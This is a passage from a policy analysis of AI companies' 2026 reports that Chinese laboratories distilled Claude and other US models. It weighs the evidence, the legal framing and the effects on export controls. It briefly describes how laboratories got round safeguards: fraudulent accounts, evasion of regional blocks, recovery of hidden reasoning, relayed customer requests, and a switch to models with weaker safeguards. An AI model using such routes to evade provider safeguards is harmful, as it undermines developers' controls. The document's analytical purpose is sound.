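| The three laboratories used Claude against its terms of service and regional limits | Internet addresses, data about the requests, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies | Shown, as far as unpublished logs can show it |
| They wanted the answers as training data | Huge volumes of repetitive prompts about a few skills; MiniMax's timing | Inferred, on good grounds |
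| The answers explain a significant part of their progress | None | Asserted |
| Models trained this way lack safeguards | General reasoning | Inferred |
| Foreign armies, spies and police can then use them | General reasoning, with no example | Inferred |
| Distillation therefore strengthens the case for chip controls | The claim that extraction at scale requires advanced chips | Inferred, and dependent on the third step |

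On the first step, getting round the regional block proves little by itself, as with the scientists in the biology cases, because Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China and anyone there who wants to use it has to do this. But 24,000 accounts are far more than a curious researcher would need. An American competitor with a legitimate account would also have broken Anthropic's terms by training a rival model on Claude's answers.

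The best evidence for the second step comes from the MiniMax campaign. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and matched the timing of the traffic to MiniMax's public product plans. MiniMax also moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Many ordinary customers switch that quickly when a better model comes out, so the switch proves little by itself, but combined with the repetitive prompts it leaves few innocent explanations.

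Anthropic was less consistent about safeguards. It wrote that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards", and two sentences later that they are "unlikely to retain" them. The second claim is probably right, because the filters around Claude stay on Anthropic's servers and a laboratory can discard any refusals it collects. But a Chinese laboratory also decides which safeguards to add when it trains a model without Claude. Distillation therefore makes the world less safe in this respect only if it brings a dangerous ability sooner or to more people, which also depends on how much the copied answers help.

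MiniMax and Moonshot made about 99 per cent of the exchanges that Anthropic counted in February, but the evidence of ties to armies and police is stronger for other companies. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, finds documented state use and research for DeepSeek and for Alibaba's Qwen models, but only indirect ties for MiniMax and Moonshot.

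The last step turned the rapid progress of Chinese models into an argument for export controls on chips, which Anthropic has consistently supported. That progress had looked like evidence that the controls were failing. Anthropic replied that the progress depended "in significant part" on American models, and that extracting capabilities at scale takes advanced chips anyway. Training a model on the answers does take chips, but the answers themselves come from computers that serve Claude, which is much of their attraction to a laboratory short of chips. A former Alibaba engineer made this point to Reuters, whose review of more than 300 Chinese documents appeared in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), saying that the answer to one expensive query can be used repeatedly. If that is right, tighter chip controls limit what Chinese laboratories can do with copied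 answers but also give them more reason to copy.

Anthropic's position is also hard to test against outcomes, because slow Chinese progress would suggest that the controls work and fast progress would suggest that China is copying. A test would require knowing how fast the Chinese laboratories would have progressed without the copying.

The post is, however, a much more complete securitizing move than OpenAI's report on the data-centre cartoons. Anthropic named the adversaries, warned of bioweapons and mass surveillance, said that "the window to act is narrow" and asked policymakers to join in a rapid response. On Floyd's reading, the post meets the first condition of the four-part test. It might also meet that condition on the Copenhagen School's stricter reading, but only because of the warning about bioweapons, and none of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic described concerned bioweapons.

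### How much text is 16 million exchanges?

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helped build the open model Olmo 3, replied the same day in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the usual meaning of distillation has changed. In the original technique, from 2015, a student model learned to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigned to every possible answer. Companies that sell access to a model don't reveal enough of those probabilities, so a rival collects the text of its answers and trains its own model to predict that text. Lambert would rather call this synthetic data, which he says is arguably the most useful everyday tool for improving a model.

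He then estimated how much text the laboratories had collected. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Lambert guessed that each response ran to between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens. For the 16.4 million exchanges of Moonshot and MiniMax, that gives

16.4 million × 10,000 = 164 billion tokens

16.4 million × 25,000 = 410 billion tokens

or, in his rounded figures, 150 to 400 billion. The comparable training set for Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens. The two companies could therefore have gathered roughly 8 to 20 times as much, which Lambert called a substantial amount that could meaningfully improve a model. The same guess gives DeepSeek between 1.5 and 3.75 billion tokens, less than a fifth of Olmo 3's set. Lambert expected the effect on DeepSeek's next model to be negligible, and suspected that Anthropic listed the company first because Americans had heard of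 it.

The weak point is the length of a response, which Anthropic hasn't published. A long coding session might fill 25,000 tokens, but when a laboratory uses Claude to grade its own model's work, as DeepSeek did, the useful part of the reply can be a single score. Lambert also warned that volume is a crude measure. Researchers have often found that adding a strong teacher model's answers to the training data makes the student model worse, for reasons that are hard to predict, and making those answers useful takes research.

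His other argument is about reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training rewards the successful ones. The attempts have to be the model's own, so a laboratory can't copy them from Claude, and producing them takes most of the computing. As the leading models improve through this kind of practice, copied answers can replace a smaller share of the work. Lambert concluded that Anthropic was right to be concerned but that distillation was not crucial to the Chinese laboratories' abilities. His views on policy were closer to Anthropic's than that conclusion might suggest. He thought that stopping distillation completely was almost impossible and that restricting chip sales would do far more.

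### Lambert's objection to the word

In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert called "distillation attacks" a "horrible term". He accepted that some Chinese laboratories were hacking or manipulating American services and that someone should stop them, but he objected to blaming the training method, distillation, for how they got the data. He proposed "jailbreaking or abuse" instead ("jailbreaking" means getting a model to do something its developer has blocked).

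Almost everyone in the field distils. Nvidia's Nemotron models draw heavily on Chinese open models, and Olmo draws on a mixture of open and closed ones. When a lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, Musk answered "Partly". AI companies' terms generally forbid using their models' answers to build competing products, but before the Chinese cases Lambert knew of only one prominent instance in which a company had restricted corporate accounts for breaking this rule.

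It can also be hard to say where distillation ends. Lambert described a developer who uses a GPT model to produce examples, trains a small program on them to turn PDF files into clean text, and then trains a new language model on that text. GPT may have written none of the text, but the new model would be different without it. Lawmakers who wanted to restrict models "distilled" from American ones would have to decide whether this counts. Lambert feared that a vague law would scare universities and small companies away from Chinese open models, for which they have no immediate substitute, while the Chinese laboratories carried on.

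He has a stake in this because he builds open models with the method he is defending. Anthropic also openly acknowledged, in the second paragraph of its post, that distillation is "a widely used and legitimate training method". But people repeat a short label more often than the paragraph that qualifies it, as in Mahmood's testimony. By September, Anthropic had formally defined "illicit distillation" as requiring secrecy, industrial scale and a lack of permission. That definition answers part of Lambert's objection, though Anthropic still wrote "distillation attack" in the same report.

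### Is it theft?

On 22 April 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing called "Stealth Stealing". One witness was Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) said there was "strong evidence" of Chinese companies using distillation to advance their own research. She also said that public information doesn't show how significant distillation is, and that it's unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese companies can follow American ones so closely.

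Stealing a model means taking its weights, the file of numbers that training produces, and it gives the thief everything the model can do. Distillation yields only training data, which may let a rival speed up or skip some stages of its own work. Toner compared distillation with other losses that she considered at least as important, including a 2023 break-in at OpenAI, the confidential files on AI chips that a Google employee was convicted of taking, and four terabytes of data that hackers had taken from a supplier of training data two weeks earlier. On policy, she worried that companies might move analysts from looking for Chinese cyberattacks to fighting distillation.

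Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, asked what property a distiller would be stealing. Copyright protects a model's code, which a distiller never sees, but not machine-generated text without enough human authorship. Patents don't apply either, and the laboratories haven't claimed they do. A trade secret must be secret, but anyone with an account can get Claude's answers. Breaking the terms of service is a breach of contract, and calling every such breach theft would make the term far too broad.

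Sokhansanj saw more promise in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Since a 2021 Supreme Court decision, breaking a website's terms has generally not been enough to violate the Act, but getting back in under a false identity after the company has cut off access could be. The offence would then be the deception rather than the training, which is close to Lambert's position.

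Toner was more open to the trade secret argument and thought distillation could count as improper acquisition if it let a company recreate a rival's training data. Sokhansanj had considered a similar argument and accepted that the case would be different if distillers could obtain a model's full hidden reasoning, but wrote in July that there was "no evidence that's happening".

He also pointed out that, by Anthropic's count, DeepSeek had made the fewest exchanges of the three companies, yet it was among the strongest Chinese developers. One would expect the opposite if copying Claude were the main source of strength. He recommended that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation find out how much distillation contributes before Congress enacted new restrictions.

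### The numbers in September

Two months later, Anthropic reported distillation campaigns on a much larger scale, all of which it attributed to Chinese laboratories with high confidence.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
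| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Alibaba alone made about nine times as many exchanges as the three laboratories in the February post combined. DeepSeek made about 80 times its February total in a fortnight. Lambert's judgement that DeepSeek's use of Claude was negligible may have been right in February, but it can't be applied to July. Sokhansanj's inference from DeepSeek's small total is much weaker for the same reason, although the July traffic can't have helped the models that DeepSeek had already released.

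The report also undercuts his remark about hidden reasoning. Claude normally shows users at most a summary of its reasoning, and Anthropic wrote that Moonshot and DeepSeek had recovered the fuller version. If a court accepted this, the trade-secret argument would be stronger than it looked in July. The reasoning is also usually more useful than the answer for training a student model.

The link to state users is stronger too. Alibaba and DeepSeek, the two companies with documented state use in SCSP's report, now account for most of the exchanges. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Requests that reached Claude through DeepSeek exposed working passwords for a Russian government database. One Moonshot customer, probably affiliated with the Chinese army, was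 asking about surveillance footage of a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. In February Anthropic had argued only that foreign armies could end up using capabilities distilled from Claude. This customer was using Claude itself, though through a relay rather than a distilled model.

These relays fit Lambert's view that the real abuse is the means of access. Anthropic described stolen credit cards, stolen credentials, and customers whose private data went to a foreign company without their knowledge. These acts would be wrong even if nobody trained a model on the outputs.

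They also make the totals harder to interpret. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests in one ten-day period and saved "at least a portion" of the exchanges. Zhipu used most of its 3.4 million exchanges to clean up text it had already collected. Alibaba also had Claude help with its research and software. An exchange in September's table may therefore be a training example, a customer's question, a text-cleaning task or technical help. Lambert's guess about length implies that Alibaba's exchanges contained 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, but that is not a reliable estimate of the size of a training set.

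A company with a perfect copy of Claude would not need to send its customers to the original. Moonshot and DeepSeek may have done so because their own models were still noticeably worse, because they were short of chips, or because they wanted the conversations as data. Anthropic does not say which.

The figures still come from the company that made the accusation. SCSP, which is sympathetic to the companies' case, labels the earlier counts "provider-reported allegations, not independently verified". The practice itself is better documented because Chinese researchers have published accounts of it, so the disagreement is over how much of it occurs, whether it is permitted and what effect it has. In November 2024, according to AsiaOne, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described using about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help train a Qwen model, and in April 2025 Alibaba's researchers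 described a more systematic pipeline that used GPT-4.

### What the copied answers added

Nobody outside the Chinese laboratories has published a measurement of how much training on American models improved their leading models. An American official told Reuters that the US government believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed this, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered. Just Security quoted Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, calling distillation "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress. He also called it theft.

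Small experiments show that the method can work very well. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small, three-billion-parameter open model from Meta on worked solutions from three commercial models. It compared the result with the original model and with a version trained only on questions and final answers.

| Training of the small model | School maths (GSM8K) | Harder maths (MATH) |
|---|---|---|
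| None | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Worked solutions from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Worked solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Worked solutions from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

On school maths, the model scored about 50 percentage points higher when trained on worked solutions than when trained on final answers alone. On harder problems, the gain was between one and five points. The untrained model scored below one per cent, which suggests that it often failed to answer in the expected form, so some of the improvement may have come from learning how to set out a solution. The experiment supports Anthropic's general claim that a student model can learn a lot from a teacher's reasoning. But it provides very little evidence about Qwen or Kimi, which are far stronger at such tasks to begin with and have far less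 to gain from worked solutions to school problems.

Anthropic's research is closer to the question. It wrote in September that distillation can produce "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and agentic work with fewer exchanges than the laboratories had collected. It also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the copied text contains little about them. The second finding would matter a great deal, because a laboratory could acquire a dangerous skill without asking the original model about it. But Anthropic gave no scores, model sizes or comparison, so readers can't tell how large the uplift is.

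The timing of Chinese progress doesn't settle how much copying matters either. SCSP reproduces an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines more than 50 benchmarks, but warns that "convergence does not establish causation". On this index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by that November. A later comparison puts it at 5. Most of the catching up came before the campaigns Anthropic has described, which is evidence against those campaigns having caused it. Earlier copying from OpenAI could still have contributed, but no comparable figures exist for it.

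How much copying Claude matters depends on how good the same Chinese model would have been with the best other data available. That data could be quite good. Lambert wrote in *How distillation is used today* that developers of open models have struggled to improve their recipes by switching to the strongest models as teachers, and that the best teacher is often a smaller, surprising one. Many such models are free to download. If one of them would have worked almost as well, copying Claude could have given a laboratory a lot of useful text but made little difference to the final model. Lambert thinks copied answers help most when a model enters a new field, such as research-level physics, where American laboratories are far ahead and good examples are scarce.

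The laboratories' behaviour is some evidence on the other side. Alibaba ran nearly 3 million exchanges on its busiest day and shifted to a second pool of accounts after Anthropic banned the first. It could have used free models instead, so it presumably expected more from Claude. However, it may have gained time or money rather than an ability it could never have developed by itself. That distinction matters less to Anthropic's business than to national security. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, argues that even a head start compounds, because laboratories increasingly use their current models to build the next ones. Lambert reports a friend's opposite argument that laboratories dependent on copying never learn what they would need to take the lead. The Shanghai researchers who trained a model on o1's answers gave their colleagues much the same warning.

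As recently as 1 December 2026, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, called the influence of distillation only "plausibly significant", but thought it deserved attention partly because it is easier to fix than other sources of Chinese capability. Toner and Lambert both doubt that it is easy to fix. Anthropic's account of Zhipu gives some support to both views. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, but gave up after the safeguards spoiled its attempts. Its employees then moved to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

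## Did the reports change export controls?

American officials adopted much of the AI companies' account of distillation in 2026, but by the end of November they had changed almost no trade law because of it. The distillation reports are the most likely to have had such an effect, because Anthropic tied its February post to chip policy, while in most reports on hacking and propaganda, companies asked only for vigilance or better information sharing. Whether the February reports changed anything depends partly on where policy was heading before they came out.

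### Policy before February 2026

The chip controls of October 2022 came 16 months before the first AI company threat reports. In January 2025, the Commerce Department put the Chinese developer Zhipu on the Entity List for advancing China's military modernisation (Just Security, *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, March 2026). CNAS counted no sanctions on Chinese AI developers since 2024, but its count omits both Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute that builds models, which was listed in March 2025. The broader point still holds, because such listings are rare and these two were made on military grounds.

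DeepSeek released R1 in the same month as Zhipu's listing, and many commentators called it a Sputnik moment for American AI. Congress responded without waiting for a threat report. In April 2025, the House Select Committee on China accused DeepSeek of copying American models, based partly on information from OpenAI. A month later, according to Just Security, Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies testified that distillation was "an emerging threat to American AI leadership" and recommended new laws against it. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for stricter enforcement of the chip controls and for agencies to help AI developers protect their work from hackers and disloyal staff.

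The Trump administration then loosened the controls. As part of a trade truce with China, it suspended until November 2026 a rule that extended restrictions to companies at least half owned by restricted ones. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China. In January 2026, the Commerce Department replaced its presumption of denial for these chips and a comparable AMD model with case-by-case review.

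Anthropic published its report on the GTG-1002 hacking campaign in mid-November. Of the reports on Chinese state hackers, it was the most likely to tighten export policy by itself, but policy loosened within a month. The report may have limited the loosening, though nobody has produced evidence that it did. The distillation reports came later, so the loosening is not evidence about their effect.

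### Three days in April

On 22 April 2026, the U.S. House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a group of bills on export controls. One was H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar had introduced a week earlier. The committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's page tracking the bill.

As introduced, the bill would give the State Department and other agencies 180 days to identify foreign entities that had carried out "model extraction attacks" on American models. The State Department would publish the names in an AI Model Extraction Attackers List. The committee that decides who goes on the Entity List would have to vote on whether to add attackers, and the president could freeze their American assets.

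The compulsory vote covers only attacks that happen after the assessment is finished, so the campaigns Anthropic described in February would not by themselves require the committee to vote on anyone. The president's power to freeze assets, however, does cover those earlier campaigns.

The definition of an attack, by contrast, is broad. Breaking terms of service that forbid training on a model's answers is enough, even without a false identity. The attacker must be foreign but need not be Chinese, so a Belgian start-up that trained a product on Claude's answers could qualify. Elon Musk has said that xAI partly distilled OpenAI's models, but the definition excludes xAI because it is an American company. The bill also lists model weights among the things attackers acquire, although distillation doesn't yield them.

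One clause of the bill reads much like Anthropic's February post, although the bill cites no company report and uses neither "distillation" nor "industrial-scale". Under the clause, officials may use several signs to infer that someone was querying a model to train another: the volume, structure and timing of the queries, their concentration on particular capabilities, the coordinated use of many accounts, and a match with the other model's development timeline. Anthropic had cited all of these signs as evidence against the three laboratories, including the match between MiniMax's traffic and its product plans.

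Anyone investigating distillation would look for high volume and multiple accounts. The development timeline is a less obvious sign, more likely to occur to someone who had watched a campaign unfold. The drafters probably got it from a company, but the company could have shared it privately. Moolenaar chairs the select committee that received OpenAI's memo in February and had accused DeepSeek of distillation ten months earlier. His position was much like that of Mike Rogers, the committee chairman whom Mandiant quoted in 2013, who was persuaded before Mandiant's report came out.

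If the bill passed, it would make the government depend on AI companies for evidence. The companies could share information with the Commerce Department in confidence, and the State Department could not publish confidential details without the owner's permission. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, described a concern that the list of attackers might rely too much on disclosures by AI companies and too little on independently verified evidence. One proposed remedy was to publish a summary of the evidence for every accusation. That would be a good amendment, because a company on the list would otherwise have trouble rebutting evidence it couldn't see.

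The bill has not become law. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* said the bill's supporters might attach it to the annual defence bill. On 15 November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged the government to pass the distillation bill and put the Chinese laboratories on the Entity List.

The day after the committee's vote, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum accusing mostly China-based entities of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems". Anthropic had described "industrial-scale" campaigns two months earlier. The phrase is common enough in discussions of Chinese espionage that officials could have chosen it independently, so it is only modest evidence that they borrowed it from Anthropic.

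Kratsios based the accusation on information that the government said it had but did not publish. He promised to share intelligence with companies, develop defences with them and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that the accusation could complicate Trump's upcoming visit to Beijing. A promise to explore measures suited the timing because it threatened China's laboratories without committing Trump to anything before he met Xi Jinping.

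On 24 April, the State Department sent a cable telling its diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments. TechRadar reported that the cable mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three laboratories in Anthropic's post. By September, American agencies were accusing six companies of copying, which in some cases they dated to 2025.

A rough calculation shows how strongly this match suggests that officials used Anthropic's post. Suppose DeepSeek was bound to appear in the cable, because everyone in Washington had heard of it, and officials picked two more names at random from the other five. There are ten possible pairs, so they would have reproduced Anthropic's list one time in ten. The choice was hardly random, and Moonshot and MiniMax may have been the obvious names, which could raise the chance to three in ten. If officials were working from Anthropic's post, the match was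 close to certain. The match is therefore at least three times as likely if they used the post as if they did not.

Of these documents, the cable shows the clearest sign of a published company report's influence. As in Mandiant's case, a firm's public accusation probably made it easier for officials to raise the matter openly. But the cable called only for conversations and created no export licence requirement.

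### The list that nobody published

In mid-June, Reuters reported that an interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List in 2025. Approval normally leads to a listing, but the administration had held off to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. Stan (2026) wrote in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that "the politics declined to ratify" what the bureaucracy had decided. A source in Malay Mail's (2026) version of the story said that some of the companies left off the list had supplied Russian drones recovered in Poland.

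The distillation reports came out in February 2026, so they can't have caused the 2025 approval. Officials also had other reasons for concern about DeepSeek. In 2025, a senior State Department official told Reuters that the company had supported China's military and intelligence operations. Researchers have also found dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models, and CNAS describes one such system at a unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan.

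The reports could still have helped to get the approved listing published. This should have been fairly easy, since officials had done the preparatory work and the listing needed no vote in Congress. Anthropic and OpenAI had just given the administration a new reason to act, but four months later it still hadn't published the listing. In *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper Global Times cited experts who called the delay "a positive signal".

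Adding DeepSeek to the Entity List would have had more effect in 2026 than a year earlier. When the Commerce Department was refusing nearly all sales of advanced chips to Chinese buyers, a listing added little to the restrictions. After the department began considering H200 sales case by case in January, a listing would have restored the presumption of denial for DeepSeek alone. The change made the Entity List more effective against individual laboratories, and may also have made withholding a listing a more valuable concession in trade talks.

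Anthropic also wrote to Congress in June, accusing Alibaba of distillation. Its February post had not named Alibaba. A letter reaches lawmakers more directly than a public report does, but this one came too late to influence H.R. 8283, which the committee had already approved. Alibaba was missing from the April cable but appeared on the agencies' September list, as one would expect if the letter had influenced them. However, the agencies dated Alibaba's copying to late 2025 and also accused StepFun, a laboratory Anthropic did not accuse in February or September. They evidently had other sources, so they may have already known about Alibaba when Anthropic sent its letter.

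The government sometimes went public before the company did. On 22 July, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reported that a senior White House official had accused Moonshot of using Fable to build its new model, Kimi K3. Anthropic didn't publish its figures on Moonshot's summer campaign until September, so Anthropic's report can't have prompted the accusation. Anthropic could plausibly have told the White House privately, or the government could have found out by itself.

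### The September advisory

On 8 September, the FBI, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, issued the most detailed government account of distillation so far. The title of their joint advisory (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) describes the campaigns as "industrial-scale", the word that Anthropic and then Kratsios had used. Apart from this wording, the advisory draws less on the published reports than one might expect.

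The agencies' document contains information that no single developer could have taken from its own logs. The agencies listed the versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok that Moonshot had copied, whereas each American company sees only the traffic to its own models. They also wrote that Moonshot had used GPT-4o data to train Kimi-K2, which happened after the data had left OpenAI. That claim suggests a source inside or close to the Chinese companies, though an analyst could also have inferred it from similarities between the models. The agencies also described how laboratories bought access through grey-market resellers, known as "transfer stations", and how teams of developers shared bulk subscriptions.

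The evidence behind these details is not public. In their account of DeepSeek, the agencies cite only DeepSeek's own technical report, and only for the well-known $5.6 million training cost. They call the figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of copied data. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* presented this as a direct attack on the claim that a leading model could be built for the price of a London house. But DeepSeek had stated in the same report that the figure covered only V3's final training and excluded earlier research, including research on data. Many people who repeated the figure ignored this qualification.

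The advisory's account of the Chinese government's role is more careful. The agencies wrote that the companies had "likely" acted with the government's knowledge. If they used the word as the intelligence directive defines it, they meant a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. They gave no confidence level or reasons. Claiming that the government knew about the practice is also much weaker than claiming that it ordered it, and the government could have learned about it from papers published by Chinese researchers.

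The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' model development, not a supplement to it. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale alone can't establish it. They wrote of "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", and Nathan Lambert's comparable training set for the open model Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens. "Billions" could mean a few billion, which would only supplement a set that size, or a few hundred billion, which could be its core. The later totals for Moonshot and Alibaba in Anthropic's reports make a large role for distillation more plausible at those two companies, but don't settle the question.

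Moonshot's list oddly includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download and modify. Learning from it doesn't require creating a false account or evading a regional block. The agencies may have listed every American model Moonshot learned from, whether or not this was permitted. If so, the lists include permitted use as well as the misconduct they are meant to document.

### Dates that don't fit

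The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. Several of the American models did not exist during that period. Fortune (2025) dates V3 to December 2024 and R1 to January 2025. The table compares the dates of DeepSeek's main releases with those of the models on the agencies' list.

| Date | DeepSeek | American models on the list |
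|---|---|---|
| By December 2024 | V3 | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| January 2025 | R1 | |
| February to May 2025 | Updated versions of V3 and R1 | Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 previews, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| July 2025 | | Grok 4 |
| August 2025 | V3.1 | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 |
| September 2025 | Experimental V3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| December 2025 | Final V3.2 | |

The two other entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't exactly match the name of any OpenAI product. The first could be GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024, or both could be smaller versions of GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. So at most three of the twelve models were available before DeepSeek released the original R1.

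OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September, well after mid-2025. DeepSeek could not have used either for the original R1 or V3. The most charitable explanation is that "R1 and V3" meant whole families of models. DeepSeek could then have used Claude 3.7 for the R1 update of May 2025 and GPT-5 for one of the later V3 versions. Sonnet 4.5 came out on the same day as the experimental V3.2, so DeepSeek could realistically have used it only for the final version in December. The list makes sense on this reading, but the period should have run to the end of 2025.

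So the sentence is wrong about the dates, the American models or what DeepSeek trained. The error looks like careless editing, perhaps by someone who merged information about different periods. DeepSeek may still have copied American models, since GPT-4o was available for months before R1 and OpenAI had seen signs of copying by January 2025. The agency may also have had good evidence and summarised it badly.

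The mismatch matters most for the original R1, which caused the shock in Washington. Most of the models on the list came out later, so they can't explain its success. The advisory also isn't proof that DeepSeek built the original R1 by copying Claude, because Anthropic had not yet released the Claude models it lists. Outsiders can check release dates but not whether StepFun copied GPT-5.2, so this error is some reason to doubt the care taken over the claims they can't check.

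The agencies recommended that American companies look for suspicious accounts, subtly degrade the answers they give to suspected distillers and share intelligence with one another. These non-binding recommendations fit the risk-based pattern fairly well, although the rest of the document names six adversaries and describes a danger to "U.S. technological leadership".

### The autumn

As of mid-October, the administration had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). A week later, members of both parties proposed a milder response, a bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on countering distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). One sponsor made a commercial argument more than a military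 one, complaining that it was "incredibly expensive" for American companies to stay ahead and that distillation rewarded stealing over innovation.

The Commerce Department tightened the chip controls in November. An interim rule restricts sales of AI chips to other companies' data centres in countries under an American arms embargo, and requires licences for five more countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Anthropic had argued for strong chip controls in a February post, but the threat reports are not needed to explain the rule. Officials had worried for years that Chinese companies were getting access to restricted chips through data centres in other countries, which the rule is meant to stop. Just Security had reported in March that Chinese laboratories were carrying their training data to computers in Southeast Asia.

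On 20 November, the House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. The Select Committee announced the results in *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The full report, hosted by the Homeland Security Committee, finds that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". Its recommendations include a call to "impose costs on illicit extraction".

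The committees gathered their own evidence, including documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and received classified briefings. These documents can show why American companies buy cheap Chinese models, but Airbnb's files are unlikely to show how Alibaba trained Qwen. The chairmen wrote in their foreword that "federal investigations" had found that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to harvest American models' answers. Their public source for this was the September advisory.

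An accusation can gain authority in this way even if no one adds evidence. AI companies described fraudulent accounts in February, the agencies described much the same conduct in September, and by November legislators could present the accusation as the result of federal investigations. The agencies probably added information of their own, since the advisory includes details about several companies' models. But readers can't tell how much of the advisory came from the companies, so they can't assume that it independently confirms the companies' reports.

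The foreword also directly cites a report from an American developer, which it does not name. According to the foreword, the developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest freely downloadable model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. The National Institute of Standards and Technology separately assessed the model and called it the most capable of its kind in cyber work. The legislators therefore had a government test consistent with the company's claim, but they had none for the claim that China's progress depends on copying.

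Zhipu had been on the Entity List for twenty months by then. The listing may have slowed the company, and nobody knows what it would have built with better chips. But it evidently did not stop Zhipu from building a dangerous model or from using Claude, which is available over the internet without any shipment of goods. This weakens the case for answering distillation with Entity List designations. FDD Action (2026), the advocacy arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, supports H.R. 8283 because it says distillation lets China evade the chip controls, but adding a laboratory to the list would close that route only if the listing made the laboratory stop distilling.

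The Commerce Department then added seven companies in Southeast Asia to the Entity List on 25 November. One of them, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). The other six are linked to Megaspeed, which investigators suspected of routing restricted Nvidia chips to China.

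Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the rule, which bases the listings on a "significant risk" of diverting advanced computing goods to unauthorised users. The department would very probably have listed the Megaspeed companies even if Anthropic had published nothing, since the investigation of Megaspeed began in 2024, long before Anthropic accused anyone of distillation. Anthropic accused Alibaba in June and the agencies did so in September, and within three months Alibaba's subsidiary Apex was on the list. Only in Apex's case might the distillation claims have mattered, by making officials less patient with Alibaba, but nothing in the rule indicates this.

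### Weighing the causes

The main documents and decisions meet the last three conditions of the test unevenly. The distillation case meets the first condition because, at least on Floyd's reading, Anthropic's February post made a securitizing move.

| Step | Did people with power accept the claim? | Did a trade rule change? | Sign that company reports helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 8283, April | Yes, one committee unanimously | No | Signs of an attack resemble Anthropic's |
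| White House memorandum, April | Yes | No | The phrase "industrial-scale" |
| State Department cable, April | Yes | No | Names the same three companies |
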